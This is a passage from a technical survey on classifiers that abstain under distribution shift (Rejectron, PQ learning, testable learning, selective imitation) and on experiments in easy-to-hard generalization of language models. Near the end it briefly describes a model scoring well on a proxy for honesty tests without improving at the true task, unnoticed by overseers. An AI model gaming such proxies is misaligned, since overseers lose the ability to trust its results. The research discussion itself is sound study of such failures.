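Goldwasser and colleagues tested the value of unlabelled inputs on handwritten letters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. They used two test sets, each half lower-case letters. The other half was capitals in the first set and, in the second, thousands of near-copies of a few images that the classifier had misclassified, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns what to reject from the training data alone, had an error rate under 1% on the set with capitals but failed on the near-copies. A simpler method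 trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and rejected those that looked like test images. It had low error on both sets and rejected few ordinary lower-case letters.

### How many target problems the learner rejects

Source rejections also limit target rejections:

target rejections ≤ source rejections + total variation distance.

One can produce a target problem by drawing a source problem and then, with probability equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions, replacing it with another problem. If the learner rejects the final problem, either it also rejects the original or the original was replaced.

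In the running example the distance is 0.5, so a learner that rejects 1% of the source rejects at most 51% of the users' problems. If source and target share no inputs, the distance is 1 and the learner may reject every target input.

The bound can be much too pessimistic when the source covers most of the target. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a classifier of edible mushrooms trained on 100 equally common species. Its users ask equally often about ten species, nine from training and one new. The distance is 0.91, mostly because the nine familiar species are more common in use than in training. But a learner that never rejects a training species can reject only the new one, which is 10% of the target.

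A finer bound explains the difference. Where the density ratio is at most r, the fraction of the target that the learner rejects is at most r times the fraction of the source that it rejects. In the running example, easy problems have a density ratio of 0.5, so if the learner rejects 1% of the source, the easy problems it rejects make up at most 0.5% of the users' problems.

### Small classes and wrong classes

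Rejectron rejects a problem because some rule in the class fits the training labels but disagrees with h on that problem, not because the problem is hard or outside the training data's support. A small enough class may contain no such rule.

In the odd-or-even example from the section on assumptions, the training data contains every string of up to five symbols. All automata with at most three states that fit this data give the same answers on longer strings too, so Rejectron answers strings of any length. If the class allows 13 states, it includes the automaton that switches to the opposite answer after five symbols, so Rejectron rejects the longer strings.

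The smaller class is useful only if it contains the true rule. If the developer allows only three states but the true rule is the 13-state automaton, the odd-or-even rule is still the only one in the class that fits all the training labels. Rejectron then answers every long string instead of abstaining, and every answer is wrong.

Even a slightly wrong class can greatly weaken the guarantees. Suppose the best rule in the class has the same small error rate on source and target, and the developer knows this rate. The next table shows what Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems imply with unlimited data. The second column is a lower limit that no learner can beat in the worst case, and the last two are upper limits for Rejectron.

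| Error rate of the best rule | Unavoidable errors plus rejections | Rejectron's target errors | Rejectron's source rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.35% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 30% | 57% |
| 4% | 7.1% | 65% | no useful limit |

The guarantee would be nearly worthless if no rule in the class had an error rate below the 4% of the model in the running example. Purely random labelling mistakes matter less, because the learner can correct them with enough extra source labels.

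### A faster way to find what to reject

Rejectron's search needs a training method that finds the rule with the fewest errors on arbitrary labels, including deliberately flipped ones. No fast method is known for many classes of rules. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replace this search with an easier task. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a classifier on the source and splits the inputs by whether the classifier answers "yes" or "no". Within each part, it repeatedly trains a second classifier to flag target inputs but almost no source inputs, and rejects whatever this second classifier flags.

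The split is necessary even in a tiny example. Suppose each rule divides a map into "yes" and "no" with a straight line through its centre. The source contains one point due north and one due south, and the target adds one due east and one due west. The labels of the first two don't determine the labels of the other two, so the learner should reject east and west. But opposite points always lie on opposite sides of the line, so no rule can put north and south on one side and east and west on the other. After the split, north and east might be in the same part, and a line through the centre can separate them.

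Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to learning to avoid one kind of mistake almost entirely when labels may be wrong. They give evidence that both tasks are harder than ordinary learning with correct labels but easier than learning with arbitrary label errors. For example, conjunctions (rules that join conditions with "and") are easy to learn from correct labels, but a fast PQ learner for them would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

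### Abstaining at a fixed price

Developers often know roughly what an abstention costs, such as the price of asking a person. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) set this cost at α, where a wrong answer costs 1. Their method considers every rule in the class that fits the training labels, and chooses how often to abstain on each target problem so that the total cost under the worst of these rules is as low as possible. This calculation uses only things the learner knows. If the class contains the true rule, the expected cost per target problem is at most

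α × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

With α = 0.1, d = 2, 10,000 examples of each kind and the distance of 0.5 from the running example, the limit is 0.05 + 0.006 = 0.056. The first term is like the distance term in the total-variation bound, but it uses the loss for an abstention instead of the full loss. A tighter version compares the target with a multiple of the source, so with enough data, the limit in the mushroom example comes mainly from the new species.

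If the source and target distributions are the same, the first term disappears and the bound shrinks like d/n, as in ordinary learning. The method avoids PQ learning's slower rate because it doesn't have to keep source rejections low as a separate goal.

The fixed-penalty method can also answer problems that Rejectron would reject. Suppose the class contains ordinary arithmetic and five alternative rules, one for each length from 6 to 10 steps, each differing from arithmetic only at its own length. With ε below 0.1, Rejectron rejects all five lengths, one after another. But at most one alternative can be the true rule, so answering every hard problem with ordinary arithmetic gives an average loss of at most 0.1 per user problem. Abstaining on all of them gives an average loss of 0.5α. The fixed-penalty method therefore abstains if α is below 0.2 and answers if it is above.

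### Refusing a whole batch

A learner can also accept or refuse the target as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), if the learner accepts, it must return a classifier whose target error is at most ε. It must accept if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

This is a weaker requirement than PQ learning, and Klivans and colleagues show that any PQ learner can also meet it. The weaker requirement allows faster learning, and they give efficient algorithms for several classes, including halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. These algorithms assume nothing about the target inputs, but the source inputs must follow a known, simple distribution, such as a normal distribution.

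One technique compares the source and target averages of the input features, and of their powers and products, and rejects the target if any of them differ noticeably. Using only the number of steps, it would reject the running example. Like the two-sample tests in the previous section, the technique can also reject a target that the source covers completely. A second technique estimates the boundary of a halfspace very precisely and accepts the target, even after a large shift, if few target inputs lie where the boundary is still uncertain.

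When no rule in the class is perfect, the error guarantee has to grow with λ, the best rule's combined error on source and target. Developers cannot estimate λ without labels for hard problems.

The tests based on averages can reject a target that differs from the source by far less than ε in total variation. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) developed versions that accept differences of about ε. Their algorithms find combinations of features that are much larger on the target than on the source, and remove the inputs responsible. The same technique gave the first PQ learners for halfspaces and decision trees whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, again for simple source distributions. A distance of 0.5 is still far more than the tolerant tests are guaranteed to accept.

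### Stopping partway through a solution

A model that works in steps can also start on a hard problem and stop before it makes a mistake. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert. The learner has the expert's situations and actions from a training environment, but only the situations from a test environment. For word problems, a situation could be the problem and the results so far, and an action could be the next operation.

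The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that matches all the training demonstrations, along with a small set of validators, which are other policies that also match them. The chosen policy acts as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. Because the expert's policy is unknown, the validators stand in for it, and they have to disagree with the chosen policy no later than the expert would.

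A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. Suppose we draw K validators and one stand-in for the expert at random from the same set of policies. Each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the stand-in is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The paper extends this to an expert who could be any policy in the set.

If the policies are deterministic and the class contains the expert's, the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and in the test environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. With n demonstrations of each kind, the bounds on how often it stops in training and how far it falls short of the expert in testing both shrink roughly like 1/√n. For a fixed class of policies and a fixed limit on the total cost, these bounds don't get worse as the solutions get longer. For ten-step solutions,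 applying Rejectron separately to every step would need about 100 times as many demonstrations.

If the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, the bounds include a term of order √Δ, where Δ is the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point. With Δ = 1%, this term is of order 10%. As in PQ learning, how often the learner stops in the test environment is bounded only if that environment is similar to the training environment.

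Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on a simulated moon lander, training the learner without wind and testing it in wind. When the learner stopped, the expert took over. With a suitable threshold for disagreement, the learner almost never handed over control when there was no wind but often did in wind, and the two together performed better than the learner alone.

For hard problems, the method needs unlabelled data that show the situations an expert passes through while solving them, which for word problems means the intermediate results. Such data don't exist for problems that no expert can solve.

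### What abstention costs the user

The next table shows what each method could do in the running example if its class is large enough to contain rivals on every hard problem.

| Method | What it can decline | Result for users |
|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | Single problems | Answers to most easy problems, none to hard ones |
| Fixed price | Single problems | The same if abstaining is cheap, otherwise some unproven answers to hard problems |
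| Testable learning | The whole batch | Possibly no answers, even to easy problems |
| Selective imitation | The rest of a solution | Unfinished solutions to hard problems |

The labelers in this example are reliable on problems of up to five steps, so Rejectron mostly answers problems that people could have solved themselves. It abstains on the longer problems, where the labelers needed help.

If each abstention counts as a fixed loss α, a system with a 4% error rate on the easy half of user problems that abstains on the hard half has an average loss of 0.02 + 0.5α per problem. At α = 0.1 this is 0.07. But if rejected problems go to the labelers, who get 30% of the longer ones wrong in the example behind rule C, α is at least 0.3 and the average loss is at least 0.17. If an unanswered problem is as bad as a wrong answer, α is 1 and the average loss is 0.52, the upper end of the full-loss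 interval.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention can also harm groups that are rare in the training data, by withholding correct answers from them more often than from others. Like Kalai and Kanade, they worry that developers will use abstention as a substitute for collecting representative data. The rejected problems can instead guide that collection. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a cluster of rejected lung scans could alert doctors to a new disease, though perhaps too late for the first patients.

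## What experiments on easy-to-hard generalization say about the theory

Language models trained on easy problems often do well on hard ones, sometimes nearly as well as models trained on hard problems. This is consistent with the earlier sections, in which easy labels never ruled out an error rate of 100% on uncovered problems, because a model can succeed without a guarantee that it will.

### Why success does not contradict the theorems

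According to the impossibility theorems, every learner does badly on hard problems under at least one labelling rule that fits the easy labels. A learner would have to do well under every such rule to contradict the theorems, but an experiment tests it under only one.

Suppose the model in the running example is tested on hard problems with known answers, and its error rate on them, u, is 10%. The target risk is then 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is inside the full-loss interval of 0.02 to 0.52. If rule B, which adds 1 to the ordinary answer after five steps, gave the correct answers, the same model would get at least 90% of hard problems wrong. The known answers therefore rule out B, which the easy labels could not do.

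Experiments can still make an assumption more or less plausible. If models trained on easy problems keep succeeding on hard ones, the prior in the average-case analysis can reasonably give more weight to rules that models extend correctly, at least for similar tasks.

### Ten easy examples in a prompt

An early positive result came from Hase and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama-2-70B. In their main experiments, they put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, and they also fine-tuned the model on 160 examples. The examples were either all easy or all hard, and the test questions were all hard.

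Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

It is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones and 0% if they don't help. The table shows the results when the examples are given in the prompt.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
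| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8k (word problems) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

The 95% margins are wide for every dataset except ARC. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the p-value for a difference from zero was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect was also weaker when the examples and test questions differed more in difficulty. On college test questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

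The measure compares two training sets, so it can be high even when u is high. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard problems wrong without examples, 40% with hard examples and 42% with easy ones. The easy examples recover 90% of the gap, but the target risk in the running example would still be 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.23.

The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing what to label. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples usually gave better results on hard questions when hard examples cost twice as much to collect. In one test on MMLU, easy examples were also the better choice when at least 10% of easy labels, and twice that share of hard labels, were wrong.

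### Judges trained on easy problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* starts from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Its experiments use MATH, which sorts competition problems into five levels. Levels 1 to 3 count as easy and come with solutions, while levels 4 and 5 count as hard and come only as questions. The paper trains reward models, which score solutions, on the easy levels and uses them on all five.

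One use is to sample many solutions to a problem and take a vote weighted by their scores. With 1,024 samples per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of 500 test problems. The other use is reinforcement learning, which brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0%. Both figures combine easy and hard levels. The next table separates the levels for the smaller model, trained on two different collections of solutions.

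| Training | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Second collection, easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Second collection, solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. Of the roughly 260 hard test problems, reinforcement learning raised the number solved by about seven with the first collection and three with the second, which could be chance. Training on solutions at all levels did no better on the hard problems than training on easy ones alone, although u was still 84%.

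The evidence from voting is stronger, because weighting the votes by the reward model's scores helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. In programming, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 6.0%, when a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts.

One possible reason why judges transfer is that the steps in hard and easy solutions overlap. Some of these reward models score each step of a solution separately. An eight-step solution lies outside the easy training data, but each of its steps may resemble a step in a shorter solution. This overlap would not help a model catch a mistake that appears only when several steps are read together.

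### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues suspected that human measures of difficulty had made earlier results look too good. They collected the graded answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models for each dataset from a public leaderboard. They then fitted the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

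P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 higher, the chance is 88%.

They divided each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. The datasets were ARC, GSM8k, MATH, MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries). They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy before fine-tuning.

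Gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, for example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but poorly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also unreliable, and training on the hardest BBH bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. On ARC, there were almost no gains in any bin. On GSM8k, Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but Llama models mostly did not.

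The difficulty ranking seems reliable. It barely changed when Kordi and colleagues used only a quarter of the models, and newer models not used to estimate difficulty also did worse on the harder bins.

The negative gains are harder to interpret because fine-tuning can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by language models. Some bins are also small (each MuSR bin has about 76 questions), so a change of a few points in one bin means little, and the evidence comes from the pattern across datasets and models.

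These results conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues compare training on easy examples with no extra training, whereas the supervision gap is measured against training on hard examples. If training on hard examples barely helps either, training on easy examples can match it without improving the model.

A gradual decline across bins resembles the Lipschitz condition from the section on assumptions, which limits how fast the error rate can change. But a developer could not use these bins to bound u, because the Rasch model needs graded answers to every question, including the hard ones.

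### Recent results on newer models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train models on one MATH level at a time. The models trained on hard levels also did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy levels did poorly on hard ones. This difference was not visible in the average scores over all five levels, which were nearly identical for both groups.

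The same caution applies to *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which studied training a student model with a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on GSM8k scored, on average, within two points of students trained only on very hard mathematics problems. Both groups generally did worse than students trained on a varied mix.

*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a clearer success. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with fewer rotations, such as three, could also solve cubes scrambled with four or five. The structure of the puzzle may explain this. After one correct move, a cube scrambled with four rotations is in a position that three rotations can produce, so the model soon returns to familiar positions. Similarly, a recurrent model can handle a long text if its internal states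 stay within the range covered in training.

### The same procedure in a different form

Difficulty is not always the largest obstacle to generalization. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* uses planning problems that ask for the shortest time to finish a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel. Each problem is given as ordinary text, a graph and computer code, and the same procedure solves all three versions.

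In one experiment, Qwen models were trained on 802 simpler problems and tested on more complex ones in the same form. Every training method improved results on the harder problems except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. Training on graphs or code did not reliably help with problems in ordinary text, even at the same complexity. One model trained on graphs simply added up all the times in a text problem.

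A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained first on graphs and then on text reached 78% accuracy on text problems, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on text alone. The number of steps in a problem would therefore be a poor measure of its distance from the training data here, because a longer problem in a familiar form was effectively closer to that data than an equally long one in a new form.

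Canavan and colleagues looked for other features that could mislead a model. In their easy-to-hard method, they trained a linear probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used the probe to judge harder statements. They compared this method with several that need no labels.

- **Distracting features.** When asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all methods, including the easy-to-hard probe, tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.
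- **Rare failures.** The probe distinguished malicious from safe computer commands fairly well in a 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. In an 8-billion-parameter model the figure was 0.67.
- **Questions without a right answer.** The methods were about as confident about political value judgements as about solutions to mathematics problems.

The first result is a realistic counterpart to rule B. Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so a probe that always tracks truth and one that tracks politics whenever a statement is political give the same answers on them. Canavan and colleagues found no method that handled all three challenges reliably, and combining methods helped only partly.

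### Hard problems in the pretraining data

The training and test data may overlap more in these experiments than they appear to, because the models' pretraining text probably contained solutions to hard problems. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples draw out knowledge from pretraining, however hard the question is. They also tried trivially simple examples in the test's format. Results still varied with the examples' difficulty, so the format alone did not explain the gains.

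Chen and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning fits this explanation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 68.8% of the MATH test before further training. Training raised this to 74.0%, whether it used the separate training problems or the test problems themselves. If the training had taught new methods, using the test problems would probably have helped more. Chen and colleagues instead conclude that the benchmark no longer measures generalization well.

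Small models without broad pretraining tend to fail at easy-to-hard generalization. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models trained at a single level of length and structure were nearly perfect at that level but did very badly elsewhere, especially on deeper structures. Written-out reasoning steps almost always helped. Ni and colleagues' models failed completely on longer or deeper tasks missing from their pretraining. But all these models are much smaller than Llama-2-70B, so comparing them with it does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

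The pretraining explanation is still a hypothesis, and it has two versions that call for different tests.

Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule out that the open models they used had memorised the answers to the test questions. Repeating the experiments with new hard questions, written after the models' pretraining cutoff, would test this. If easy examples still help as much, memorisation does not explain the benefit.

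Alternatively, the model may have learned general methods from other hard problems. To test this, researchers could pretrain two identical models on the same text, but with all problems above a chosen difficulty removed for one of them, and then fine-tune both on the same easy problems. If pretraining supplies the missing overlap, only the model pretrained on hard problems should do well on the hard test. Artificial problems make this practical because a program can set their difficulty. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) uses such problems to study deductive reasoning and reports the accuracy on familiar difficulties minus the accuracy on greater ones. In the running example, this gap would be u − 4%.

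If the second version is right, we can infer little from success on college physics about problems nobody has solved, because pretraining text contains no solutions to them, although it may contain the methods a solution would combine.

### Easy for people, hard for models

The other possible reason is that problems labelled easy are not easy for models. Most human measures of difficulty correlate only weakly with Kordi and colleagues' estimates of difficulty for models. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth, and two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A college question about classifying an enzyme falls in the easiest tenth.

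If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, one in ten "easy" examples would come from the hardest tenth for models. A training set of 160 would contain about 16 of these hard examples, and a prompt with ten examples would contain at least one about 65% of the time. An experiment that appears to use only easy examples would then include some hard ones, and the section on partial overlap showed how much a few hard examples can change.

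Some of Hase and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Their models did worse on harder questions by nearly every measure of human difficulty, so difficulty for people and difficulty for models are related. When they instead measured difficulty by how well smaller models predicted the answers, training on easy examples still recovered most of the gap.

A direct test would sort questions by how hard they are for people and how hard they are for models. Researchers would train one model on questions that are easy for both, and another on the same number of questions that are easy for people but hard for models. They would then test both models on questions that are hard for people and for models. If the mismatch between human and model difficulty explains the earlier successes, the second model should do clearly better.

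Even then, the third-grade question about the ball would not cover a college physics question, because overlap does not depend on difficulty. The result would instead suggest that the model's representations of the two questions have something in common.

### Success that nobody can measure

All of these experiments use hard problems with known answers. Developers most need easy-to-hard generalization for questions that people can hardly ever label reliably, even with great effort, such as unsolved scientific problems. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such questions.

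Bowkis and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of a true task and a training proxy. The true task might be to design an experiment that shows whether an AI model is behaving honestly. The proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which people can grade. If those tests do not measure honesty reliably, a model can become very good at predicting their results without getting better at the true task. Nobody could see this from its proxy scores, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

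Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to check a proxy. The first is to understand generalization well enough to predict when success on the proxy will carry over to the true task. The impossibility results imply that any such prediction needs an assumption that labels for the proxy cannot confirm. The second is to get better at judging the true task, for example by splitting it into parts that people can check. They caution that some parts may still be hard to judge, and that errors in different parts may be related, which makes the results hard to combine.

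Two kinds of stand-in task have been proposed for research on both approaches. Some are hard for a non-expert to grade but easy for an expert, who can supply the correct answer afterwards. Others come from research completed after the model's training data ends, so the result is known but the model cannot have memorised it.

Suppose models trained on easy problems meet a 10% limit on target risk on all 20 such tasks tested. If the tasks are a random sample from some pool, we can be 95% confident that models would miss the limit on at most 14% of the tasks in that pool. But the pool contains only tasks that somebody could eventually grade. The intended task, which nobody can grade, has probability zero in that pool, so overlap fails between the tested tasks and the intended one, just as it does between easy and hard problems.
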